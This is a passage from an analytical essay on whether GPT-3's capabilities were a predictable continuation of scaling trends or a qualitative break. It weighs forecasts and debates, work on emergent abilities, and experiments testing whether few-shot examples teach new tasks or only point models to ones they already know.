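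But the format did not help every model. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points, and with only one solved example it did worse than the zero-shot prompt at every size. Given several examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat Turing-NLG, which was six times larger. Larger models gained more from the examples, so few-shot accuracy rose more steeply with size than zero-shot accuracy did. This is compatible with a continuing trend, since a steep curve may still be smooth, but the trend in few-shot scores was not the one people had been watching in 2019.

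LAMBADA gives a second estimate of how many years early GPT-3 came. From GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, the record rose by 4.8 points in about a year. At that rate, GPT-3's zero-shot score was about a year and a half early, which matches Barnett's estimate from the Penn Treebank, and its few-shot score was about three and a half years early. But if the trend starts in 2016, when the name-guessing rule got 7%, the record rose by about 17 points a year, and even the few-shot score was less than a year early. The choice of starting point changes the estimate by a factor of about four, and the shorter trend is based on only three models.

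### What a smooth curve leaves open

Loss is a proxy for what people want from a language model, and it can improve smoothly without usefulness doing the same. Kaplan and colleagues, who established the power law, wrote that it would be important to find out whether better loss leads to better performance on tasks, and that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared this to the economy, whose steady overall growth does not reveal the particular inventions behind it. They therefore did not claim that the power law settled whether GPT-3's abilities would arrive gradually. Critics of the trend view go further and say that perplexity is the wrong thing to measure.

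Yudkowsky objects that any process has some step that is "continuous on some level", but its effects on the world can still jump. One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. An hour earlier, the pile was almost able to do so, but nobody got a small amount of power from it. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a better benchmark score. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Both increases look the same on a logarithmic scale.

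These examples show that what a system is good for can change suddenly even when the curve is smooth, but they do not show that this happened with GPT-3. That depends on whether abilities appeared at its size that nobody could have predicted from smaller models, which a chart of perplexity cannot show.

The trend view is also vulnerable to hindsight, because once a result is known, it's easy to find a measure on which it falls on a straight line. Yudkowsky told Christiano that it wasn't enough to be unsurprised by GPT-3 afterwards and that he should have said so in advance. Christiano agreed that it was hard to say who had been proved wrong when neither side had written down predictions, and he pressed Yudkowsky to make some. When a critic asked for anyone who had predicted in 2018 how many parameters few-shot learning would need, Barnett could not name one. He replied that he was addressing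 a much less specific question, whether someone extrapolating charts in 2018 could have expected a model with roughly GPT-3's measured scores by about 2021 or 2022.

That narrower claim is reasonable, and the loss data support it. It still means that GPT-3 came one or two years early, which people can fairly call abrupt in a field where the largest models had grown elevenfold in the previous year. A forecaster in 2019 who extrapolated the Penn Treebank record over time would have predicted GPT-3's score later than it came. One who extrapolated the loss curve over compute would have been about right, but only after guessing that a single company would soon use 80 times as much compute on one model as it had on GPT-2.

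## The view that GPT-3 was a qualitative break

People who see GPT-3 as a break mostly accept that the loss curve was smooth, but they argue that nobody could predict from it what the next model would be able to do.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned different kinds of things. In his account, GPT-2 had learned to do common language tasks such as summarising, while GPT-3 had learned to follow directions and to pick up new tasks from a few examples, which he calls meta-learning, or learning to learn. He points to arithmetic, anagrams and SAT analogy questions, none of which OpenAI had trained the model to do.

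Gwern thought it odd that this leap mostly didn't show up in the standard benchmarks. In his view, nobody who saw only GPT-3's scores on the Penn Treebank or LAMBADA would have expected its jokes or its mostly working JavaScript tutorials. He thought the few-shot scores might have prepared a reader for them, but only one who already considered meta-learning important. He urged people to read samples of the model's writing and suggested that somebody build a benchmark for this kind of flexibility. His evidence was therefore partly his own impression of the text, which other people could not easily check.

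He also proposed a way that smooth training could produce a sudden ability. He pictures a large network as a collection of smaller sub-models that compete to predict the training text. A sub-model that memorises sums is simpler than one that can add, so it does well at first. But web text contains more sums than a network can memorise, and past some point the sub-model that adds becomes the more efficient way to predict it. Learning from examples could have arisen similarly, because the web contains so many slightly different tasks that a general method of learning tasks works better than a separate method for each. He suggests GPT-2 was too small or shallow for this, or had not trained long enough on enough data.

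This is a guess, and it doesn't include a size at which the switch should happen. Its plausibility also depends on which of his explanations for GPT-2's failure is right. If the model was too small, a threshold in parameters makes sense, but if the problem was its data, a model of the same size trained on better text might also have learned from examples. The length of training probably wasn't the cause, since by the rough estimate given earlier GPT-2 processed more tokens than GPT-3, though with many repeats.

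Yudkowsky holds a similar view because he thinks a smooth process can have sudden effects. In 2021 he complained that gradualists point to a quantity that grows smoothly and then predict that abilities will grow gradually too. He likes to compare AI with human evolution. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the argument, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees' abilities are not very different from monkeys', but humans have mathematics and spaceships. Someone who knew only the neuron counts could not have predicted which increase would change abilities more.

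Put as premises, the argument about GPT-3 goes like this:

1. What matters about a language model is what people can use it for.
2. No rule known in advance connected a model's loss to its uses.
3. Nobody forecast the size at which few-shot learning would appear.
4. So the smooth loss curve did not predict the event that people cared about.

### Whether usefulness jumped

Most people would agree that a model's uses matter more than its perplexity, but it is harder to show that GPT-3's usefulness jumped. Yudkowsky did not think it had jumped in economic terms. In September 2021 he told Christiano that GPT-3 had very few applications, and compared it to a self-driving car that is worth almost nothing because it can handle only 99% of road situations. He also asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any metric captured the qualitative change that many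 people said they felt. Christiano wanted to discuss an actual application. He thought GPT-3 was still "really dumb", and pointed out that spending a hundred times more is a lot more money.

Another participant in the 2021 debates used revenue to illustrate the jump. If GPT-3 was the first language model anyone sold successfully, revenue from such models would have stayed at zero for years and risen shortly after GPT-3 appeared. Barnett replied that every new product goes from no revenue to some, so this kind of jump does not set GPT-3 apart.

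Barnett is right about that, but the participant had a better point. To forecast sales from the Penn Treebank chart, a person would need to know the perplexity at which a model becomes good enough to sell, and nobody knew that number. In Go, by contrast, a forecaster could plot the ratings of computer programs and see when they would reach the level of human professionals.

### From loss to abilities

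Gwern made the same point in 2021 using loss measured in bits per character. He wrote that nothing about a loss of 0.80 explains why a model with that score is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. He suspects that the loss curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, one for each thing a model learns, and that it looks smooth because the abilities rise at different model sizes.

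*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) later described the same pattern. It was written by researchers at Anthropic, several of whom had co-written the GPT-3 paper. It compares overall loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so the score on it can change quickly while overall loss changes slowly. Its clearest case is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The scores of the seven smaller models form a nearly flat line with a slight upturn at the end, and no one could have told from them whether the next model would score 20% or 80%.

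Even so, the premise that no rule connected a model's loss with its uses is too strong. Ganguli and colleagues stress that lower loss goes with better average scores across many tasks, which they call the predictable half of the picture. In one of their experiments, larger language models were better at recommending products or media, though none had been trained for it. Barnett gave an example from before GPT-3. Google had plotted its chatbot's perplexity against people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were, and the points fell close to a straight line. He expected most practical measures to behave this way, though he said arithmetic might be an exception.

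A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have predicted that a model with much lower loss would be better at most things and hold a better conversation, but could not have predicted that it would be able to add three-digit numbers. How strongly this supports the case for a break depends on how many of GPT-3's abilities were as hard to predict as addition, and Brown and colleagues reported fairly smooth gains on most of their tasks.

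### Who predicted it, and who would bet

The premise about forecasting is the best supported. Gwern asked Barnett for anyone who had foreseen few-shot learning at a given model size. Barnett could name nobody, but he thought the question was far more specific than the claim he was defending. In the same comment, Gwern also invited him to describe the best system of November 2023, only two years ahead, if such things were so easy to predict.

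Barnett answered that a missing prediction counts against a theory only if its supporters were making predictions at all. Another participant thought the lack of predictions was itself informative. The ability to predict what a model could do from its size would have been extremely valuable, they argued, so if nobody was doing it, it was probably too hard. They acknowledged that OpenAI had made a prediction of a kind by betting heavily on scale and winning.

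Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford went further than Gwern in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), writing that GPT-3's in-context learning was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Nobody had specifically trained for it, but "nor anticipated" is an overstatement. Radford and colleagues had already put example pairs in GPT-2's prompts in 2019, and OpenAI said at the time that it expected scores on prompted tasks to rise with more computing power and data, though it had not published a forecast of how well the method would work at a given size.

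Before GPT-3, Gwern had thought that models such as Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG showed the scaling curves starting to bend, and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. Part of his surprise was therefore that the trend had continued, which complicates his case for a qualitative break. In 2021 he wrote that GPT-3's impact came from showing that the trendlines held, which shocked those who had written off simple scaling. Barnett took this as support for Christiano, who had advised extrapolating trends.

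Christiano and Barnett then said that if abilities jump while loss is smooth, Yudkowsky should name an ability that would jump and bet on it. Barnett proposed the chatbot ratings as a measure, and Christiano offered to make predictions about revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark. Yudkowsky replied that the right milestones are hard to define in advance and much easier to find after the fact. He said he could loosely claim that GPT-3 "started to be useful without retraining", but that such a statement was no good for a bet. He asked Christiano in turn to name the headlines of the next five years.

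Yudkowsky's difficulty is real, but it weakens his use of GPT-3 as evidence. A theory that predicts only that some surprising ability will eventually appear fits almost any history. Barnett also found it suspicious that the things said to jump were hard to measure, while the things that improved smoothly were easy to measure. Arithmetic is the best counterexample, because it is easy to measure and performance on it rose sharply.

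Yudkowsky also conceded that someone who had watched several other planets develop AI could have used the smooth trends to predict the jumps, because they would know where on the trend line each ability appears. On this reading, GPT-3 was a break in what people could foresee, but not necessarily in how the models improved. Christiano could accept most of that. One commenter compared this to computer chips, where people could not use the steady fall in the cost of transistors to predict when the iPhone would arrive, but could use it to predict that more surprises of that sort were coming.

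### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) formalised the idea of an emergent ability, one that only larger models have. In few-shot prompting, an ability counts as emergent if scores stay near chance up to a certain model size and then rise well above chance. Unlike Gwern's impression of a leap, this pattern can be checked by giving the same test to models of increasing size.

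Wei and colleagues collected examples from earlier work. These are the ones that show most about GPT-3, along with two tasks that it failed.

| Task | Smallest model well above chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
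| MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Grounded conceptual mappings, such as learning compass directions in a grid made of text | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher (DeepMind), 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, deciding whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM (Google), 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

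Training GPT-2 took roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than a fifth of the lowest threshold here. If these thresholds are right, GPT-2 could not have done any of these tasks from a prompt, and anyone who tested only GPT-2 and smaller models would have had no sign that GPT-3 could.

The thresholds are less precise than they look. The 13-billion-parameter model counts as the threshold for three-digit sums, though according to Ganguli and colleagues it got only 8% of the additions right. A threshold of 175 billion means that the ability appeared somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, since OpenAI trained nothing in between. According to Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), GPT-3's arithmetic emerged over "only a 30x increase in model size", but 30 times is nearly five doublings. Researchers also use "abrupt" loosely. In one of Ganguli and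 colleagues' three examples, the share of correct computer programs written by a set of Google models rose from 6% to 13% as the model doubled in size.

TruthfulQA is a doubtful case for a different reason, because its creators chose the questions to trip up GPT-3 models.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for an ability is not fixed. They found 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored near chance while a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better, possibly because of its training text or design. They also accept that scoring rules like exact match can make steady improvement look sudden, though they think this explains only part of the pattern. Critics have since given this explanation much more weight. Wei and colleagues' paper collects examples, so it cannot show what share of GPT-3's abilities appeared suddenly.

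With a few-shot prompt, GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned systems on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Wei and colleagues regard this as a turning point in how researchers thought about language models. But they say these abilities are not necessarily emergent, because the scores had risen smoothly and predictably with model size. Some of the strongest evidence that a prompt could replace fine-tuning therefore comes from tasks on which scores improved gradually.

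*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the definition and includes few-shot translation among the examples, but warns that researchers dispute how sudden these abilities are.

### Was there a single unlock?

Some people make the stronger claim that in-context learning was one threshold and everything since has been refinement. The novelist Robin Sloan comes closest to saying this about GPT-3 itself. According to hpc.social's *Robin Sloan- AGI is already here!*, he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually taken to mean AI with abilities as broad as a person's) has existed since GPT-3, because every earlier landmark system did only the one thing its makers had trained it to do.

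Agüera y Arcas and Norvig make a similar argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, though about the leading models of 2023. They say that the most important parts of AGI already exist, and that current models have crossed a threshold by performing competently on tasks they were not trained for. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, called this an "epic act of goal-post shifting" in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He is disputing what should count as general intelligence, so one could agree with him and still think that GPT-3 crossed some lesser threshold.

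Gwern thinks there is a threshold for meta-learning that GPT-3 crossed and GPT-2 did not. He expected larger models to gain new abilities, not just refine existing ones, and asked what else would emerge as the loss kept falling.

The clearest evidence against a single threshold is that abilities appear at very different model sizes. Among Brown and colleagues' models, few-shot translation rose from about 5 to 25 BLEU between roughly 100 and 400 million parameters, well below the size of GPT-2, while three-digit arithmetic took 13 billion or more. Word in Context took 540 billion, in the later model PaLM. Prompting techniques can also depend on size. Wei and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, did not beat ordinary prompting until about 100 billion parameters.

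A defender can reply that tasks require more than the ability to learn from examples. A model may understand from a prompt that it should translate or add but lack the French or the arithmetic, so one general ability could produce many separate thresholds. This reply is fair, but it works less well for Word in Context. A model that can write fluent English presumably knows the common senses of most words, yet GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when shown a solved example. Brown and colleagues blamed GPT-3's design or training objective, but PaLM, which has the same basic design, later succeeded at three times the size.

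Large gains have also come from changes other than size. Wei and colleagues report that OpenAI fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on human feedback, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger models for a broad range of uses. Whether that counts as a refinement depends partly on how the word is defined. If the small model could already do the tasks and the extra training only made it do them when asked, then it had the ability at less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. If the training gave it the ability, then reaching GPT-3's threshold was not the only way to get it.

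A better test would compare each model's score with and without examples in the prompt, across many tasks and sizes. The single-unlock claim predicts that examples help very little below some size and help on most tasks above it. The claim would be doubtful if the help grew gradually or started at widely different sizes for different tasks. LAMBADA gives a little evidence. Examples roughly halved the smallest model's score, which fits a threshold, but with several examples a model of 2.7 billion parameters already beat Turing-NLG. If there was a threshold on that task, it was far below 175 billion parameters and not far above the size of GPT-2.

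## The view that few-shot results were overrated

Sceptics accepted OpenAI's measurements but thought people were reading too much into them. Some argued that GPT-3's few-shot scores were modest for a model of its size. Others doubted that the model learned anything from the examples in a prompt.

The first detailed critique appeared within days of the GPT-3 paper. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger who works in machine learning, called the model "just a bigger GPT-2". He liked GPT-2 enough to run a Tumblr bot on it, and he thought it was the real advance because it showed how much transformers improve with size when few people knew this. By 2020 everyone knew, he argued, and the name "GPT-3" would have suited any of the last three large models from other groups equally well.

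He also thought that OpenAI had turned a good demonstration into a weak competitor. Nobody would choose to summarise articles by typing "TL;DR:" after them, but GPT-2's attempts were interesting because it had so little preparation for the task, and he compared it to a child prodigy. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues were competing for benchmark scores, and the model lost on many benchmarks. One was SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that researchers created after transformers had made an earlier set too easy. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 71.8 on it, against 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system and 69.0 for a fine-tuned version of BERT, a 2018 Google model with less than a five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. In a later comment, nostalgebraist estimated that a GPT-type model needs about 100 times as many parameters as a BERT-type model to do equally well.

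### Reading the curves

If GPT-3 were learning from its examples, more examples should help. nostalgebraist looked for charts of this effect and found only one, for SuperGLUE, where a single example helped and further ones added little. He then noticed a second chart, in which larger models gained more from each extra example. He found it more impressive, but it did not change his mind. The task in that chart, removing stray symbols from words, turned out to be among the best evidence against his view.

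His main numerical argument came from an appendix to the GPT-3 paper that plots the score on each task against model size. Loss had fallen smoothly up to 175 billion parameters, but many of these curves were flat or erratic. A commenter, dxu, saw sudden improvements in the same charts.

| Few-shot task | How nostalgebraist read the curve | How dxu read it |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Too noisy to show a trend | Flat from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters, then a jump at 175 billion |
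| CB (whether a writer believes a clause) | Too noisy to show a trend | Noise up to 13 billion, then a jump at 175 billion |
| ANLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Mostly flat, well short of fine-tuned systems | In the third round, noise up to 13 billion, then a jump at 175 billion |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | Like the other reading tests, which level off, but noisier | A jump at 1.3 billion, then steady gains |
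| Arithmetic | Appears only at very large sizes, and noisily | Mostly flat up to 6.7 billion, then rapid gains |

dxu suggested that flat curves might also jump at some size beyond 175 billion parameters, so a plateau did not prove that the design had reached its limit. nostalgebraist replied that most of the supposed jumps were the sort of bouncing around that comes from testing on too little data.

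The charts don't show whether the jumps on BoolQ and CB are noise, since each curve ends with a single point at 175 billion parameters, far from its neighbour. Noise is unlikely to explain the jump in three-digit addition. nostalgebraist also named several tasks on which few-shot prompting seemed unlikely to catch up with fine-tuning, but at least two were bad choices. GPT-3 had already beaten the best fine-tuned system on PIQA, and PaLM later did well on Word in Context. He was right, though, that the improvement was very uneven across tasks. He saw encouraging trends in translation, some commonsense tests and fill-in-the-blank exercises, but not in most reading comprehension.

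The most popular reply to the post was by Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for his forecasts of AI progress. He thought GPT-3 confirmed OpenAI's 2019 prediction that larger models would be more capable and more general. One participant reported going from about 60% to 90% confident that language models could be scaled up. nostalgebraist agreed that the trend had continued but was not surprised, since he would have expected both better scores and a remaining gap to fine-tuning. dxu objected that this was easy to claim afterwards, and that nobody had predicted the shapes of the individual curves.

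Part of the disagreement was about what needed proving, since nostalgebraist already believed, from working with GPT-2 every day, that language models understood a great deal. He compared himself to a dog owner reading a clumsy study that claims to show dogs feel empathy. He thought fine-tuning was a better way to draw out what a model knew, and that a few days spent preparing training data would beat any few-shot prompt.

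Reviewing his post later, he wrote that most of it had held up. He still thought that calling few-shot prompting "meta-learning" had confused people, and that OpenAI should have looked for new abilities instead of spending most of the paper reproducing what BERT could do. He withdrew his complaint about the name and his claim that this was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable, because knowing what happens over such a large increase in size was valuable. He had also assumed that everyone expected large transformers to behave like small ones, and found that many people did not. That concession strengthens Kokotajlo's reply, since confirming a prediction is most informative when many people doubted it.

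His biggest practical mistake was about OpenAI's plans. He had thought few-shot prompting was only a way to study the model, because "obviously" nobody would use it in practice. OpenAI then released an API that let developers use GPT-3 by writing prompts, and he admitted that this had blindsided him.

### Whether examples teach or only point

Nostalgebraist's most lasting objection was to the GPT-3 paper's arithmetic tests, in which Brown and colleagues put 50 solved sums in the prompt. He asked what the model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49, since anyone able to add would have understood the task long before. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary addition from its training text, the examples were mostly redundant. If it was working out the meaning of "+" from the prompt, it had a general ability to reason about arbitrary rules, which would be remarkable in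 a language model. He doubted this and proposed testing it with "fake arithmetic", in which familiar symbols have new meanings. A model with the general ability should do about as well on simple fake systems as on real sums.

A commenter thought that GPT-3 almost certainly had the general ability, because it did much better at arithmetic with examples than without, using the same parameters. But examples could also help a model that already knows how to add, by showing it that it should write a number and stop. So better scores alone don't show whether the examples taught the model a task or pointed it to one it already knew.

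If examples only point the model to a task it already knows, rather than teach it a new one, then a good instruction should work as well as examples, wrong answers in the examples should do little harm, and the model should still fail at truly new tasks.

### Replacing the examples with a better instruction

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-3 needed examples to translate from French to English. They argued that a handful of sentence pairs can't teach a language, so the model must be relying on what it learned in training. They used two of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, and compared OpenAI's prompt format with two of their own. The "simple colon" prompt was just "French:" and the sentence, followed by "English:". The "master translator" prompt introduced the translation as the flawless work of a masterful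 translator.

| Prompt | Babbage (BLEU) | Curie (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples scored higher than OpenAI's format with ten, and adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by only 0.1. Adding one example made both models perform worse. Reynolds and McDonell found from the output that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story, so content from the example appeared in the next translation.

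Reynolds and McDonell tested only one task, partly because they lacked money and time, and a model has least to learn from examples on this kind of task, as Brown and colleagues had acknowledged. They also could not run OpenAI's version with 64 examples, for which the GPT-3 paper reports scores of 36.4 for a model of 6.7 billion parameters and 38.3 for one of 13 billion. They assumed that Babbage and Curie were those two models, but OpenAI had not published their sizes, and later researchers put them at 1.3 and 6.7 billion. Whether Curie has 6.7 or 13 billion parameters, their best zero-shot score for it is lower than OpenAI's 64-example score for a model of that size.

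This evidence suggests that the examples mattered less than they had seemed to, and that GPT-3 could do more without them than OpenAI's zero-shot tests showed. A few words of formatting could add nearly 15 points to Curie's score, so part of the gap between GPT-3's zero-shot and few-shot scores came from poor zero-shot prompts.

### Putting wrong answers in the examples

A second way to find out what examples do is to corrupt them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and replaced the correct answers with random choices from the allowed answers. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3 at 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They scored each model both by the probability it assigned to the answer given the text and by the probability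 it assigned to the text given the answer.

Putting random answers in the examples lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions, much less than most models gained from having examples. On tasks with two possible answers, about half of the random ones are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every answer was wrong. With these, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice questions. Its classification scores fell by nearly 10% but stayed above its scores without examples.

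Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered most models' performance by 3 to 16 points. When the models scored answers directly, replacing the set of answers with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. Showing only the texts, or only the answers, was about as bad as giving no examples. The examples seemed to work mainly by showing what sort of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

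Min and colleagues concluded that their results suggest language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and answers from the examples. They added that the models do learn under a broader definition, which includes adapting to a format and a set of possible answers.

Their conclusion is weakest for GPT-3 itself. Because of the cost, they ran it on only six datasets, and none of their other models had more than 13 billion parameters. The effect of random answers also varied between datasets, at worst lowering GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. They did not test tasks in which the model writes its own answer, and they acknowledged that artificial tasks might depend more on correct examples. All of their tasks could have appeared in a model's training text, so the results do not show whether a model could learn a task that had not.

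### New labels and the effect of size

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning one. They used 16 classification datasets and three families of models, including GPT-3 in four sizes, and gave each model up to 32 examples with one of three kinds of label. Sentiment examples might look like this:

| Text | Correct labels | Random labels | Abstract labels |
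|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film. | positive | negative | 1 |
| I left halfway through. | negative | negative | 0 |
| The best acting this year. | positive | positive | 1 |

With random labels, the model can still identify the task as judging sentiment and use what it learned in training, so the score measures recognition. With abstract labels, Pan and colleagues also removed the instructions and drew a new pairing of numbers and meanings for every test question. A model can then work out that 1 means positive only by comparing the examples, so they took this score as a measure of learning.

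Recognition hardly changed with model size. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled examples, and larger models did about the same. In small models, scores with abstract labels were mostly lower than with random labels, and did not improve with more examples. In large models, they rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

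This limits what Min and colleagues' results can tell us about GPT-3. Wrong labels do little harm to a small model, which makes little use of labels, but more harm to a large one. Pan and colleagues' results also support those who saw GPT-3 as a break, since the ability that grew with size was the one that can properly be called learning. The results do not show whether that ability arrived suddenly, because the two largest GPT-3 models tested had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, with none in between. The other two families included models between those sizes, but the results for one were noisy and the other did not reach its score with correct labels.

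Work on contradictory labels supports the same conclusion. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) summarises earlier research in which large models could follow examples that contradicted their training, while small models could not. Size may not be the only factor. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that models with more of this competition do worse on few-shot prompts. When they combined the two abilities adaptively, two small models outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

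A sceptic can still object that the model in these tests can already identify positive reviews and learns only a new name for them. Pan and colleagues similarly concede that a large model might be connecting the pattern in the examples to ideas from its training, which they say one could call an advanced form of recognition.

### Unscrambling words

The sceptics' case is harder to make for the GPT-3 paper's word puzzles. Brown and colleagues scrambled words in five ways, such as moving letters around or putting random punctuation and spaces between them ("house" might become "h.o/u!s e"). They thought such puzzles unlikely to appear often in the training text, though they could not be certain. Without examples, the largest model removed the inserted symbols correctly 8% of the time. With one example it scored 45%, and with 100 it scored 67%. Its scores on the three kinds of rearranged letters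 also rose, from 2–9% without examples to 15–40% with 100. It almost never unscrambled a word spelled backwards, with or without examples.

Some of this gain surely came from clarifying the task. The prompts gave the same general instruction to unscramble the letters, whichever way the word was scrambled, so the model could learn a lot about what to do from one example. That may explain much of the rise from 8% to 45%, but it explains the next 22 points less well, because the pattern should be obvious after a few examples. Later examples seem to have helped with more than identifying the task, so the question about the fiftieth example counts against nostalgebraist here.

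A commenter on his post pointed out another difficulty. An ordinary word is usually one or two tokens, but a scrambled word is perhaps five or six different ones, and the tokens don't show which letters they contain. The commenter thought the web was unlikely to have enough puzzles for the model to memorise the connections between scrambled and ordinary words. Even so, the model must have learned how words are spelled before it saw the prompt, so solving the puzzles is best described as combining that knowledge with a procedure that the examples helped to specify.

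### Tests on newer models

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, looked for a test that a model could not pass by recognizing the task. They thought abstract labels were not enough, because a model could still recognize the task from the readable texts in the examples, so they disguised the texts. In one version, a fixed code replaces some of the words, so that every "school" becomes "apple". In the other, each occurrence of a disguised word gets a new random replacement, so there is no code to work out. Both versions disguise the same words, so a model that does better with the fixed code must be benefiting from the consistency of the replacements.

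With 20 examples, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better with the fixed code in 13 of 16 comparisons, though most of the gains were small. The fixed code raised the score of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 58.3% to 63.1% at judging film reviews and from 64.7% to 72.3% on Amazon reviews. With 50 examples, its gain on the Amazon reviews reached 10 points. On a test of what pronouns refer to, no model gained more than 2 points. The models therefore learned a little from the prompt that they could not have known beforehand, but they did not come close to breaking the code. The gain was also no larger in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion one. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that learning grows with size, unless most of the growth comes below 8 billion parameters or tests with abstract labels measure something easier.

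The recent test most similar to the fake-arithmetic test uses made-up maps. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) placed unrelated words on a grid and gave the model a long list of the words visited while wandering between neighbouring squares. The model then saw about ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Because the words were placed at random, the model could not have learned the answer from its training text.

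GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, leading models in 2025, had some success when the words lay along a line. On grids their accuracy collapsed, even though they could reason at length before answering. When Lepori and colleagues gave the two Gemini models the coordinates of every word and left them to infer the rule from the examples, both scored close to 100%.

Gemini could therefore learn an unfamiliar mapping from a few examples, which goes against the strongest form of the sceptics' claim. A defender of that claim could answer that only the words were new, because moving two squares down is a familiar kind of rule. Working out the grid from the list of words was harder. The Gemini models sometimes failed even when Lepori and colleagues asked only for a description of the hidden structure and accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size.

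## Whether models of GPT-2's size could already learn from examples

If few-shot learning arrived with GPT-3, GPT-2 should have been unable to do it. The two original papers provide little evidence on this. Radford and colleagues put example pairs in GPT-2's prompts for only two tasks, translation and Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues tested eight GPT-3 models on dozens of tasks, with and without examples, but they did not run GPT-2 on the same tests and used its published scores for comparison.

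One of the eight GPT-3 models has 1.3 billion parameters, about 16% fewer than GPT-2, so its results show how well GPT-3's training text and prompts worked at roughly GPT-2's size. Other researchers later gave few-shot prompts to GPT-2 itself.

### GPT-2 beside a GPT-3 model of the same size

On Natural Questions and translation, GPT-2's score is best compared with the two columns for the 1.3-billion model that also had examples.

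| Test | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | GPT-3 1.3 billion, no examples | One example | Several examples | GPT-3 175 billion, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, F1 | 55 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 4.1% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 29.9% |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 3.1 | 26.3 | 31.1 | 39.2 |
| English to French, BLEU | 5 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 32.6 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 52.7% (63.2% with the stop-word filter) | 63.6% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 86.4% |
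| Winograd, accuracy | 70.7% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 88.6% |

How much of GPT-3's advantage over GPT-2 came from size depends heavily on the task. In French-to-English translation, GPT-3 scored 27.7 points more than GPT-2. The 1.3-billion-parameter version, which is no larger than GPT-2, gained 19.6 of those points, or about 70%. On Natural Questions, it gained 5.6 of the 25.8 points, or about 22%. Its shares on CoQA and Winograd were 39% and 35%.

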